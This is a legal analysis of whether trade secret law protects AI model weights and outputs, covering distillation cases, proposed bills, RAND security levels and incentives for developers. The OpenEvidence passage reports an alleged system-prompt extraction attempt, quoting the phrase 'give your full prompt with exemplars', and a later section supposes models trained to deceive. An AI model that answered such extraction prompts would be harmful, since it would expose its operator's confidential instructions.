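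Compulife won its trade secret claim at the second trial, and the trial judge awarded it about $184,000 in compensatory damages and twice as much in punitive damages. The Eleventh Circuit upheld that award in 2024. Judge Brasher (2024), in *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman*, wrote that scraping can be perfectly legitimate but that these defendants were deceptive because they copied the order of Compulife's code to make the bot work. Nobody knew what share of the database they had taken, but taking enough to threaten Compulife's business was sufficient.

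An AI developer could use this reasoning against a distiller. Any customer can get individual answers from the developer's model, but collecting 16 million of them by machine could still be misappropriation, and a rival that trains a competing model on them is surely a competitive threat. Sarah Tishler, who wrote Beck Reed Riden's article on distillation, thinks it is easy to imagine a court applying *Compulife* this way.

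The comparison has a serious weakness, though, because a distiller collects text, while Compulife's competitors collected actual pieces of its secret, the insurance rates. The distiller's student model has different weights, perhaps in a different arrangement. The developer would therefore have to describe its secret as something broader than the weights, such as everything the model has learned, but customers see what the model can do every time they use it. Turret Labs lost its claim over air cargo software partly because every user could see what the program did.

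*Compulife* also didn't decide whether reverse engineering was a defence, because the defendants never argued that it was. The court mentioned the DTSA's exemption in a footnote and assumed that federal and Florida law would lead to the same result. A competent lawyer defending a distiller would raise the exemption. McCarthy suggests in *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring* that the unusual facts of the 2020 decision may limit its reach anyway.

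The developer's best argument is probably that the rival deceived it. "Improper means" includes misrepresentation, and a rival that opens thousands of accounts under false names has misrepresented who it is. But the developer still has to show that what the rival got was a secret. If the rival used deceptive prompts to extract step-by-step reasoning that the developer hides from users, the developer would have a stronger claim over that reasoning than over the model's ordinary answers.

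### OpenEvidence drops its claim

A court almost had to decide whether tricking a model counts as improper means. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs a medical AI service for health professionals, sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, in Massachusetts. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway impersonated a medical provider in Florida to get past the service's user restrictions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025).

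OpenEvidence said Pathway then tried to extract its system prompt, the hidden instructions that tell a model how to behave. Pathway allegedly added requests such as "give your full prompt with exemplars" to ordinary medical questions, as Beck Reed Riden's *ChatGPT 5 and the Next Frontier in Trade Secret Law* explains. Pathway answered that it had obtained nothing and was doing normal benchmarking. It also argued that querying a public interface is lawful reverse engineering, according to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*.

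In August 2025 OpenEvidence amended its complaint to drop the trade secret claims but kept a breach of contract claim. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models* points out that this left the question of improper means unresolved. That October OpenEvidence dropped the whole suit because Doximity, which it was also suing, had bought Pathway. It planned to pursue its allegations against Pathway in the Doximity case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025).

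Even a ruling for OpenEvidence would have helped a frontier developer only partly. A rival that extracts a system prompt gets the secret itself, because the owner hides the prompt from users, whereas distillation uses answers that the developer meant its customers to see. Beck Reed Riden reports that Tishler told the *New York Times* in June 2026 that courts had not explicitly decided whether distillation violates the DTSA. She added that a favourable American ruling would probably change little in China.

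The question also affects companies that never distil anything. A start-up might build its product on a free model and later learn that the model's maker had distilled it from Claude without permission. The start-up would be liable only if distillation is misappropriation and the start-up knew, or had reason to know, where the model's abilities came from. Tishler doesn't think the answer is obvious when the supposed secret is contained in weights that anyone can download.

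### Terms of service, rate limits and account checks

The weights stay on the developer's servers when customers use an API, so a developer that fails to stop distillation should still have a trade secret in the weights themselves. The API's terms and limits matter mainly if the developer claims that a distiller took something secret through the model's answers.

Terms of service are the easiest precaution, and both OpenAI and Anthropic use theirs to restrict training competing models on their outputs. A developer has a contract claim against a customer who breaks those terms, but the terms are weak evidence of secrecy. In cases on reasonable measures, courts mostly give weight to promises of confidentiality. A customer who is allowed to publish a chatbot's answers hasn't promised to keep them confidential, even if the customer has promised not to train a model on them.

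Limits on how much each customer can ask are more useful. They slow copying, and a rival that spreads its questions over 24,000 accounts to get around them shows that it knew it was exceeding its permission. Account checks help in the same way, because getting past them usually requires lying.

*Compulife* suggests that a court might not demand any of these. The public could pull unlimited quotes from the website, which had no user agreement when the bot arrived, according to Proskauer's *Court Rules That Scraping of Public Data by Competitor Constitutes Trade Secret* (2024). One competitor also got the software by misrepresenting his connection to a real licensee in an email, and Compulife didn't check his story. Brasher conceded that Compulife perhaps should have used a second identity check, but held that its encryption and licences were still reasonable protection.

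A frontier developer shouldn't count on the same leniency. Compulife was a small business, and the court treated its database as a secret partly because an earlier ruling in the case had already done so. AI developers have known about large-scale distillation for some time and can afford better defences. In October 2026 Anthropic announced several, including a function that stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). Once one developer adopts a precaution like that at modest cost, a defendant can ask why another developer didn't.

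### Proposals to punish distillation without a trade secret

The US government has mostly treated distillation as a national security issue. On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* by 43 votes to none. The next day the White House science office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, about foreign campaigns to distil American models, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes.

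The House bill defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The definition also requires that the attacker get round access controls, use false credentials, or break terms that specifically forbid such training. Officials could infer the purpose from the number and pattern of the questions, or from coordinated use of many accounts. They would publish a list of attackers and decide whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed companies. The president could also freeze the attackers' American property.

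The Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026) has almost the same definition but stronger penalties. It would require officials to put the attackers they identify on the Entity List, and the president to impose sanctions unless he certifies that a waiver is in the national interest.

Neither bill would make distillation a form of trade secret misappropriation or let a developer sue for it. But the government could punish it without proving that the answers were secret or that the developer had taken reasonable measures. The bills would cover a developer that clearly banned distillation in its terms of service but had almost no technical defences. They would therefore add protection against distillation without adding much pressure to improve security. They apply only to foreign attackers, so they would not cover xAI's distillation of OpenAI's models.

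The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) accepts that existing law, including the DTSA, is probably not enough against state-linked campaigns, but argues that the House definition is too broad because it relies so heavily on terms of service. The criticism is fair because a private company could decide which foreign researchers risk sanctions by rewriting its terms.

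Neither bill appears to have become law. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the House version, and Zhou found that as of October the government had put no Chinese company on the Entity List over distillation. The government might already be able to use the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which it used to sanction Linwei Ding's company, and IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends considering this. But that Act concerns theft of trade secrets, so officials would have to take a position on the question that courts haven't answered.

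Official guidance could affect trade secret cases more directly. Both bills would require the Commerce Department to publish best practices for detecting and preventing extraction. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a separate October proposal to give NIST, the federal standards agency, a similar task. Such guidance wouldn't bind courts in these cases, but lawyers on both sides would compare the developer's rate limits and account checks with it.

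## The security courts accept and the security weights need

Judges and juries have had little guidance on how to protect model weights when deciding whether precautions were reasonable. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, provides some. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and lists 38 ways an attacker might get the weights, from cracking a password to bribing an employee. It also defines five security levels, which developers and journalists now use as a common scale.

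### RAND's five levels

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | A second login check, access only to what a job requires, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of every copy, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
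| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | A central store for weights, interfaces that resist copying, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, tests of employees' integrity |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers of security |

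An interface that resists copying lets engineers run or adjust a model without giving them the weights. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted in memory even while a chip is using them, so someone who controls the machine can't read them.

Limits on outgoing data are meant to slow theft of the weights, which are a very large file. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the only line out of the machines carries one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy them. A written answer from a chatbot is only a few kilobytes, so the same line could carry hundreds of answers a second. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would do little to stop thieves and a lot of harm to legitimate use.

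The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, and others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND warned that its lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. It also concluded that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024.

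Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since started on the missing top level, publishing a first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May 2026. The standard describes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art. It begins with requirements that a developer must plan years in advance, such as constructing facilities and buying hardware. A developer that wants SL5 protection for a model it will train in 2029 may have to begin now.

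*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends RAND's scale from weights to the methods and know-how that improve AI systems, and identifies 44 ways to steal them. These secrets are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a thief may need only a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

### Where developers say they stand

The big developers publish security goals more readily than results. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which took effect in April, recommends a minimum level of security for each of several dangerous capabilities. For models that could greatly help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, it recommends a new "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals, for example through dedicated insider-risk teams and background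 checks. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI development at Google, and SL4 for one that could replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities.

Google doesn't state which level it has reached, though it writes that its security may often exceed these minimums. It follows RAND's goals but doesn't promise the specific measures RAND lists. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, welcomes the higher standard but objects that the framework still depends on Google's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

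Anthropic uses its own standard, ASL-3. Anthropic (2026) publicly lists the controls it planned in October 2024 for that standard. Employees would get only temporary access to the weights, after a written justification and approval from a colleague, and fake weights would serve as bait for intruders. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. ASL-3 therefore differs from RAND's SL3, which focuses on insiders.

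In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It recommends that the whole industry secure the most dangerous models "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but it won't commit to that unless competitors do the same. Its earlier policy was stricter, since Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

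The most specific public information about the companies' actual security levels comes from a *Financial Times* story of 4 December 2026. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anonymous sources are weaker evidence than a published audit, but the rating is consistent with Anthropic's own documents, in which SL4 is a goal for the industry.

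Some developers may also have had gaps at lower levels. RAND's SL2 forbids storing weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the lead author of the SL5 standard said this sometimes still happened.

### What courts credit and what specialists recommend

The measures that have helped owners in court overlap only partly with those that specialists recommend for weights.

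| Measure | Where RAND puts it | What courts have done |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreements | Not in its summary lists | Credited often. The Second Circuit in effect required one with Turret's licensee. German judges have rejected vague ones. |
| Confidentiality labels | Not in its summary lists | Credited. Call One lost after ignoring its own labelling rule, but the Ninth Circuit accepted two unmarked Boeing documents. |
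| Passwords | SL1 | Credited. A Delaware judge held the lack of one against Smash. |
| Need-to-know access | SL1, much stricter at SL3 | Credited. Bulgaria's competition authority required it. |
| Access logs | SL1 | Rarely mentioned in older cases. Google's logs were part of the evidence in Ding's trial. |
| Exit procedures | Not in its summary lists | Expected by Austria's Supreme Court. No known American ruling requires them. |
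| Few copies | SL2 and SL3 | Considered in *Rockwell*, but not required. Tens of thousands of loose drawings did not end the case. |
| Hardened interfaces | SL3 | Never considered in a known ruling. |
| Insider-threat programme | SL3 | Never required. Ding's jury heard about some parts of one, such as reviews of network logs. |
| Limits on outgoing data | SL4, in hardware | Never required. Google monitored certain transfers, but no known ruling considers a hard limit. |
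| Confidential computing | SL4 | Never considered in a known ruling. |

With the measures near the top of the table, a company mainly informs people that information is secret and has them promise to keep it so. These measures make sense in a dispute with a former employee, because the court has to decide whether he broke a duty he knew about. But neither a signature nor a label prevents someone from taking a file. The measures near the bottom make copying harder for everybody, including people who never promised secrecy.

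Courts haven't rejected the specialists' measures, but no owner appears to have taken a case about stolen weights to judgment. If a developer did, a judge would probably count its hardened interfaces and insider-threat programme in its favour. It is much less certain that a judge would count the lack of such measures against a developer.

Security that courts accept can fall far short of what weights need. Alder, the careful hypothetical developer, would probably win its lawsuit against the engineer who took the weights because it had agreements, an access list and logs. Yet any of the forty engineers with access could take the weights as he did. At SL3, the engineer would have needed a colleague's approval, and the ordinary interface would not have given him a file to copy.

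### An estimate for Google in the Ding case

Judging by the precautions prosecutors described, the security around the documents Linwei Ding took was probably at RAND's SL2, with parts of SL3, though nobody has published a rating. The second login check and access logs belong to SL1. Google's regular training and its ability to identify every device on its network fit SL2. Its automated search of the logs for malicious behaviour resembles the anomaly detection that RAND lists at SL3.

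The case for a full SL3 rating is weak. A system at that level should usually stop a disgruntled employee, but Google missed Ding's main uploads for 19 months. If his lawyers were right that 160,000 people could open many of the documents, access was also far wider than the small group of authorised users that SL3 calls for. RAND warns that SL2 does not cover insiders at all, and calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. On this estimate, the jury accepted as reasonable measures that specialists would not trust to stop an insider like Ding.

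The estimate is seriously limited because RAND designed the scale for weights, and Ding took technical documents that a company can't restrict as tightly as weights. Google may well have protected Gemini's weights much better. Prosecutors also had no reason to describe every precaution Google took, and the uploads ended a year before RAND published its levels.

So the verdict doesn't establish SL2 as the legal threshold. The Ninth Circuit found Boeing's guards, training and confidentiality agreements sufficient for paper documents, but they would hardly amount to SL1 for a computer system. For frontier weights, a court would probably expect more than Boeing did, perhaps most of SL1 and the basic parts of SL2, since experts agree on those measures and they cost little compared with the value of the weights.

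### Will the threshold rise?

Many lawyers expect the legal threshold to rise as industry practice improves. They have good reason to, because the test takes account of a secret's value and known threats. Frontier weights are becoming more valuable, and developers can no longer plausibly claim that they didn't expect espionage.

OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA to defend itself against foreign espionage (Constantin 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Small groups can be dangerous too. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI in September 2026 with help from an Anthropic model. If a developer loses its weights to an attack that RAND lists, it will find it harder to argue under *duPont* that the attack was unforeseeable, especially if the list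 includes real examples of it.

Better technology could also change how Judge Posner's test balances cost against benefit, by making small, repeated uploads like Ding's cheaper to investigate. Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work and have AI search the records for security threats and suspicious insiders. If this works and becomes cheap, a developer that doesn't review its logs will have a much weaker excuse than Google had in 2022.

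Defence lawyers can also use published frameworks. An expert witness can compare the developer's controls with RAND's lists and question every gap. Before 2024, the witness would have had to assemble such a list from general computer security standards, and the developer could have replied that nobody had written one for weights.

But courts seldom demand the best available protection, as *Rockwell* and the Düsseldorf ruling show. There is also no sign of a steady rise in what courts require in the older American figures, since courts in the O'Melveny & Myers study found owners' measures inadequate less often in the later decisions. Owners may have improved their security, or judges may have become more lenient, but the figures give no sign that requirements rose faster than owners' security did.

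The experts' disagreements would also slow any rise in the standard courts apply. If a defendant argues that a developer should have used hardware limits on outgoing data, the developer can find a respected specialist who thinks they don't work. The developer can also argue that confidential computing was not ready for production when RAND wrote its report. Jurors who hear two credible experts disagree may reasonably conclude that either choice was acceptable. The developer would have much more trouble finding an expert to defend an account without two-factor authentication.

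Developers also look to one another. Google's framework lets the company treat its security as adequate if it matches or exceeds what others apply to models with similar capabilities. Anthropic won't promise to reach SL4 alone. Both positions are understandable, since one developer's precautions achieve less if a thief can steal a similar model from another. But if courts judge each developer by what its rivals do, and they are all waiting for one another, the threshold could stay where it is for years. A developer accused of poor security could even quote Google's view that the most expensive protections are "likely not warranted" for a model that helps with cyberattacks.

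The security that courts require will most likely rise slowly towards SL2 and the cheaper parts of SL3. Courts may come to expect alerts for large transfers and a second person's approval before anyone exports a full set of weights, because these measures cost little and address a theft that every developer can foresee. SL4, by contrast, may require a developer to redesign its data centres, and a judge who made it a condition of a trade secret claim would be going far beyond the existing cases.

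### Why a strict standard might punish the wrong company

The main objection to a higher threshold is that it would punish victims of theft, because more of them would lose their claims while the thieves kept the weights.

A strict standard would also give the remedy to the companies that need it least. A developer at SL4 will rarely lose its weights to an ordinary thief. A small start-up is more likely to lose them and less able to afford the controls it would need to keep its claim. Courts can make allowances for a company's size, but only up to a point if its weights are worth as much as a large company's.

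Supporters of a strict standard could reply that the developer isn't the only possible victim. Writing about security in general, RAND argues that companies can reasonably set their own standards when they are protecting their own profits, but not when a failure could harm society. A stolen model might help someone make a weapon, and the people at risk never agreed to the developer's view of acceptable security.

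That is a good reason to require better security, but not to do it through trade secret law. Taking away the developer's claim would leave the public less protected from the stolen model, because the developer could no longer ask a court to order the thief to delete the weights. A regulator could instead fine the developer for carelessness and leave its claim against the thief intact.

### What direct duties add

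California, New York and the European Union have all adopted rules that apply to a developer's security before any theft occurs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the published framework. However, the law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer can comply by publishing modest commitments and following them.

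New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach. It allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Trade secret law has no such reporting requirement, and a developer that discovers a theft may prefer to say nothing.

The EU goes further on security measures. Its AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter requires developers who follow it to set a security goal that covers at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. That goal is close to RAND's SL3.

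The code also calls for many of the measures that no court appears to have considered, including a register of everywhere the developer stores weights, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, hardened interfaces, and, where appropriate, confidential computing. A signatory may use other measures that achieve the same objectives. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

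These rules could raise the trade secret threshold indirectly, although neither American statute defines what counts as reasonable in a civil suit and the European code doesn't interpret the Trade Secrets Directive. A defendant can easily find a framework that the developer had to publish. If the developer promised there that two people must approve every export of the weights, and the logs show that one engineer could do it alone, the defendant can make the argument that hurt Smash and Call One. A cautious lawyer might advise the developer to promise less in public, which would weaken the framework as a source of pressure in both kinds of case.

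## How strong an incentive the law gives developers

A developer pays for security every year, but trade secret law rewards that spending only if somebody steals the weights, a court can reach the thief, and the developer wins the case. A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much the chance of that reward should add to a security budget.

### A model with invented numbers

Suppose a developer chooses a level of security s, which costs c(s) a year. The yearly probability of theft, p(s), falls as security improves. A theft costs the developer L in lost sales and lost advantage over rivals. The developer has a probability e of recovering R, which includes damages and the value of any court order that stops a rival from using the weights. It can recover only if its security met the legal threshold, the minimum needed to keep trade secret protection.

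Below the threshold, security and theft together cost the developer an average of this much a year:

c(s) + p(s) × L

At or above the threshold, the average is lower:

c(s) + p(s) × (L − e × R)

The law therefore adds p × e × R to the value of reaching the threshold. If, to use invented numbers, p is 5 per cent a year, e is 20 per cent and R is $300 million, the law adds $3 million a year. That makes reaching the threshold worthwhile for a developer if it costs $2 million a year more than it saves in prevented thefts. If it costs $4 million more, a developer that cares only about money will stay below the threshold and do without a claim.

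The loss from theft is a much stronger reason to spend. If L is $500 million, also an invented figure, theft costs the developer an average of $25 million a year, more than eight times what the law adds. Courts are unlikely to demand much more than basic measures, so a frontier developer that takes this loss seriously has probably passed the threshold already, and the law hardly changes its security budget.

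Once a developer's security meets the threshold, the law slightly weakens the case for spending more on it, because the chance of recovering some of the loss works a little like insurance. Without any chance of recovery, cutting the risk of theft from 5 per cent to 4 would save the developer $5 million a year. If it expects to recover an average of $60 million per theft, the same improvement saves only $4.4 million.

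Nobody knows exactly where the threshold is, though the model treats it as a sharp line. Meade, in *Indecision*, complains that American courts apply the requirement inconsistently, even within one jurisdiction. To be safe, a developer may therefore do more than it thinks necessary. If a new control raises the chance that a court will accept its security from 60 to 80 per cent, it is worth a fifth of the $3 million, or $600,000 a year. That would pay for better contracts and record keeping, but not for rebuilding a data centre.

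### Thieves the courts can't reach

The 20 per cent chance of recovery is an average, and the chance varies widely between thieves. Suppose the 5 per cent risk consists of a 2 per cent chance of theft by an employee or an American rival and a 3 per cent chance of theft by a foreign state. The developer has a 50 per cent chance of recovering from the employee or rival and no chance of recovering from the state. The law still adds $3 million a year, but all of it comes from the risk of theft by an employee or rival, whom a court can reach. If every likely thief worked for a foreign state, the law would add nothing.

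In this example, cutting the annual risk of state theft from 3 per cent to 1 per cent would save the developer $10 million a year in expected losses. The developer would have this incentive even without trade secret law.

LexBlog gives a reason to think e isn't always close to zero for foreign theft. Hackers can stay at home, but a company that profits from what they took has to sell its products abroad to get the full benefit, and the victim can sue it there. Motorola's award of more than $400 million against Hytera supports this. The argument is weaker for model weights, because an intelligence agency may want a model for its own use, and a company in a country as large as China can make large profits at home.

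Neither formula includes harm to the public. If a stolen model would do $5 billion of damage to other people, cutting the annual risk of theft by one percentage point would save the public an average of $50 million a year, ten times what it would save the developer. The developer has no financial reason to consider those losses unless the victims can make it pay for them.

Some developers have promised to consider other people's interests anyway. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct materially affects. That duty could justify more security than the model does. But the duty comes from company law, and only shareholders can sue to enforce it.

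### Whether the law is meant to demand security

For much of the twentieth century, American law put little pressure on owners to guard their secrets well. The 1939 Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of case law, listed the owner's precautions as one of six factors for a judge to weigh. Defendants who had behaved badly gained little by criticising the owner's security, according to IPWatchdog (2022), and one judge compared them to a car thief who complains that the driver left the keys in the car. Courts began to examine owners' efforts to protect their secrets more closely in the 1980s, as more states adopted the Uniform Act, which specifically required such efforts.

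Friedman, Landes and Posner (1991) argue in *Some Economics of Trade Secret Law* that without legal protection, owners would spend more on guarding their secrets and rivals would spend more on getting around those protections. Much of this spending is wasteful for society, since a theft mostly moves existing knowledge from one company to another. The law can reduce the waste by punishing wrongful ways of getting a secret, a role that doesn't much resemble a security mandate. As the paper points out, the law gives no remedy against reverse engineering, which is sensible because a competitor who takes a product apart may learn how to improve it. Posner's refusal to demand perfect security in *Rockwell*, which he decided the same year, fits this economic account.

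Besen and Raskind (1991) found the approach useful but were "less sanguine" about how efficient intellectual property law is, and said that only more empirical work could settle the matter.

*The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights* (Lemley, 2008) describes trade secret law as a substitute for the physical and contractual barriers that companies would otherwise put up. A company that trusts the courts can share its secrets with more employees and partners, as Rockwell did with its machine shops. If Lemley is right, the law is working well when companies spend less on secrecy, so the requirement of reasonable measures should stay modest.

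These arguments are convincing for drawings of printing press parts but less so for model weights, because they assume that security beyond a certain point is mostly wasted. When a stolen model could harm other people, better security may benefit the public far more than it costs the developer.

In a 2011 book chapter, Robert Bone argued that the requirement itself is hard to justify, partly because the owner of a valuable secret already has good reason to guard it. The invented numbers support his argument in the case of frontier developers, since $25 million a year in expected losses should motivate them more than $3 million in lost legal claims. His argument is less persuasive for a start-up whose founders have never thought about theft, because a lawyer's warning might be the first they hear of the risk.

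In *The (Still) Shaky Foundations of Trade Secret Law*, Bone remained sceptical that trade secrets need a separate body of law. He had earlier recommended limiting their protection mostly to contract law. Contracts don't bind outside hackers, so under that approach the law would give a developer no reason to keep them out.

Among scholars, Rowe (2016) comes closest to treating the law as a mandate, in *RATs, TRAPs, and Trade Secrets*. The "RATs" are remote access tools, which let a hacker control a victim's computer from anywhere. Rowe argues that lawsuits and prosecutions work reasonably well against known offenders in the United States, such as employees, but not against anonymous hackers abroad. Companies therefore have to protect themselves, and she thinks many spend too little on it.

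Rowe treats reasonable efforts as a minimum and wants to refine the requirement with a principle she calls "technologically responsive active protection" (TRAP). Under TRAP, an owner would have to update its defences as technology changed and train its staff to use them properly. Her examples include encryption, fake documents and beacons that report where a stolen file has gone. She adds that one company's security can benefit others because their networks are connected.

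If courts can do little about foreign hackers, a developer loses almost nothing by giving up its claim against them, so the stricter test she proposes for that claim won't lead it to improve its defences. But her proposal could still work indirectly. Courts ask whether the owner took reasonable steps to protect the secret, and an engineer accused of taking weights could point to weak defences against hackers even if he didn't exploit them. To keep its claim against the engineer, the developer would need adequate defences against hackers too. It still wouldn't spend more on them than that claim was worth, which in the example is $3 million a year.

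### How the law could matter more than the sum suggests

Few companies are likely to do this calculation. A lawyer is more likely to give the board a checklist and warn, as Ethisphere's compliance guidance does, that a company with inadequate precautions may have no legal redress. That warning could easily have more effect than a $3 million entry in a spreadsheet, especially since the first items on a checklist cost little. A security manager can also use the warning to overrule engineers who don't want to lose access to a file.

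This is probably the best argument that the law affects security, though the effect is uneven. Birch, the hypothetical developer that kept its weights in an open folder, would close the folder as soon as a competent lawyer heard about it. Alder, the careful one, could take almost every expected precaution and still fail to stop one engineer from taking the weights. Rowe cites experts who believe basic steps would prevent about 80 per cent of intrusions, so getting companies like Birch to take those steps would be useful. The best state hackers presumably account for some of the rest.

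Investors can add pressure, and Anthropic has had public shareholders since its stock market debut in November 2026. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* lists legal liability and higher security costs among the risks for shareholders, and tells investors to look for disclosures about safety incidents and monitoring. An investor might also ask whether Anthropic could sue over stolen weights, but whether someone could steal them matters more. A company that misled shareholders about its security could face a securities lawsuit whether or not its weights were a trade secret.

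Insurers might go further. Rowe expects them to help develop best practices, and to offer lower premiums to companies that follow them or refuse cover to those that don't. An insurer that paid out for stolen weights would normally take over the developer's claim against the thief, so it would also want the developer to preserve that claim. But insurers have little influence over a company that doesn't buy much insurance. For example, SpaceX, which owns xAI, says in its *S-1/A* (2026) that it carries less cover than many other companies and, for some risks, none.

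Possible help from the FBI is another reason to keep good records, since agents will want to know who opened the file and when. If their help raised e from 20 to 30 per cent, the law would add $4.5 million a year instead of $3 million. But a victim may prefer not to report the theft, and Rowe notes that companies often don't know a theft has occurred.

### Why developers tightened security in 2025 and 2026

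There is little public evidence about why AI companies have spent more on security, and most of it suggests reasons other than trade secret law. The most striking example is in Anthropic's prospectus, which EconoTimes covered in *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Anthropic delayed a new model's pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for more than a month while it strengthened its safeguards against weight theft.

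A rough calculation suggests that fear of losing a lawsuit can't explain this. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic had $33.2 billion in revenue over nine months, or about $3.7 billion a month. If the delay cost just 1 per cent of one month's revenue, it cost $37 million. With the same invented values of p and e, the law alone would justify that cost within a year only if Anthropic expected to win $3.7 billion from a successful lawsuit, about nine times what Motorola won from Hytera.

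Anthropic's stated worries are partly commercial and partly public. According to *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warns in its prospectus that copying could make its products less distinctive and help competitors launch cheaper ones. Anthropic also warns that copies might lack its safety controls and raise national security concerns, and it calls model weights high-value targets for state-sponsored theft. A prospectus is imperfect evidence of motive, because lawyers write it to warn investors of anything that might go wrong, and Anthropic benefits from looking responsible. But the delay was a real disadvantage, and the company told investors that safety measures could slow it down against competitors.

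The available evidence about the other developers is consistent with this. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA to deal with foreign spies, against whom a lawsuit is least useful. Google's framework ties security to how dangerous a model is, not to what a court would accept in a trade secret case.

Other laws also give developers reasons to secure their models. California and the EU now regulate developers' security directly, and export controls may matter even more. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models worldwide, and Anthropic suspended all customer access to them until the department lifted the restrictions, as CTB with Zhou Zhou report. Anthropic's prospectus also warns of regulatory action if the company fails to keep foreign state actors from accessing or misusing its technology. Unlike trade secret law, a government's power to stop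 a developer's sales gives the developer a strong legal reason to defend against state hackers.

Anthropic's published plans go well beyond the security measures that courts reward, which also suggests that protecting its right to sue is not its main motive. Trade secret law better explains the agreements, labels and exit interviews that technology companies routinely use. Companies do not announce these measures in a prospectus, so the public evidence may understate how much the law influences their use.

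### A reason to keep safety problems secret

Trade secret law can protect training methods, failed experiments and safety test results as well as weights. *Cyber Vulnerabilities as Trade Secrets*, an essay in the online edition of the *Virginia Law Review*, points out that nothing in the definition of a trade secret excludes a security flaw, such as a code bug. A developer could make the same argument about a prompt that gets its model to ignore safety training.

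Keeping such a flaw secret for a while can be sensible, because publishing it before a fix exists would help attackers. But other developers may have the same flaw and not know it, and customers might want to know before they rely on the model. Morten observes that scholars have mostly judged trade secrecy from the perspective of the companies that produce the information. Morten's suggestion to pay more attention to others, including users and investors, seems plainly right for safety information.

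Suppose Alder spends $10 million on research and discovers that a popular training method makes models more likely to deceive people. If it publishes the result, every other lab can avoid the problem, but Alder's competitors get $10 million of research for free. Alder might keep quiet even without trade secret law, since no general rule requires companies to publish their research. The law makes silence more attractive, because a competitor that hires Alder's researchers can't lawfully use the result if Alder has protected it properly.

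Lemley's argument partly answers this concern. Alder could share its result in confidence with other labs or an outside testing group without giving up trade secret protection. The law may therefore encourage private sharing while discouraging publication. The labs that Alder chose to tell would fix the problem, but independent researchers could not check the work and the public would not hear about it.

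Direct regulation also makes some allowance for trade secrets. California's SB 53 lets developers redact them from their published safety frameworks, but developers must describe the kind of information they removed and justify removing it, as far as they can without revealing it.

### What whistleblowers may disclose

Under the DTSA, 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), a person isn't liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A person may also include the secret in a court document filed under seal. Employees who sue over retaliation can use the secret in their case on similar terms.

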